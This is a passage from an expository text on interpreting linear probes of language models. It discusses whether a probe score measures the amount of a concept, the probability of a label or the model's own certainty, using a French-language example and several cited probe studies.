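The test supports only a limited version of the claim that the score measures an amount, because a rank correlation checks only the order of the scores. The score could rise much more from one sentence on the topic to two than from eight to nine. The test also varies how many sentences concern the topic, not how strongly each one does. Hazenoot and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the scores with people's ratings of degree.

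### Why one score cannot be assumed to carry all three

The three readings can conflict even for a probe that works perfectly. Suppose a probe for French averages its score over tokens, with French sentences scoring 4 and English ones −2. A text that is two-thirds French scores 2. The word "pain" on its own might also score 2, because it could be English or the French word for bread. The first text certainly contains French, but the second may not. Any formula that converts scores into probabilities or amounts of French must give both texts the same result, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

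The model's certainty can differ from the label probability in the same way, because the probe learns from the researcher's labels. Hazenoot and colleagues also asked each model whether a sentence concerned the topic and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its answer. The probes predicted the experts' labels more accurately than these answers did in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. They conclude that the activations contain information that the model's response doesn't show. But the probes were trained on 1,000 labelled sentences, while the models had only a definition in the prompt, so part of the gap may come from the probes learning the experts' conventions for borderline sentences. If a probe follows those conventions more closely than the model does, its score estimates the label probability better but is a worse measure of the model's certainty.

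The correctness probes of Cho and colleagues are therefore best interpreted as ranking answers by label probability, and their scores would need calibration before being quoted as percentages. The evidence for measuring certainty is strongest for the direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, at least on factual questions, because low scores go with "I don't know". The averaged scores of Hazenoot and colleagues track the amount of the concept present. No probe in these studies has passed a test of all three interpretations, and each test must vary one quantity while holding the others fixed. For the French probe, texts that mix clearly French and clearly English sentences would vary only the amount. Ambiguous single words, drawn from French and English texts in known proportions, would test label probability. To test certainty, researchers could ask the model to name the language or decline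 to answer, and check whether it declines more often as the score approaches zero.
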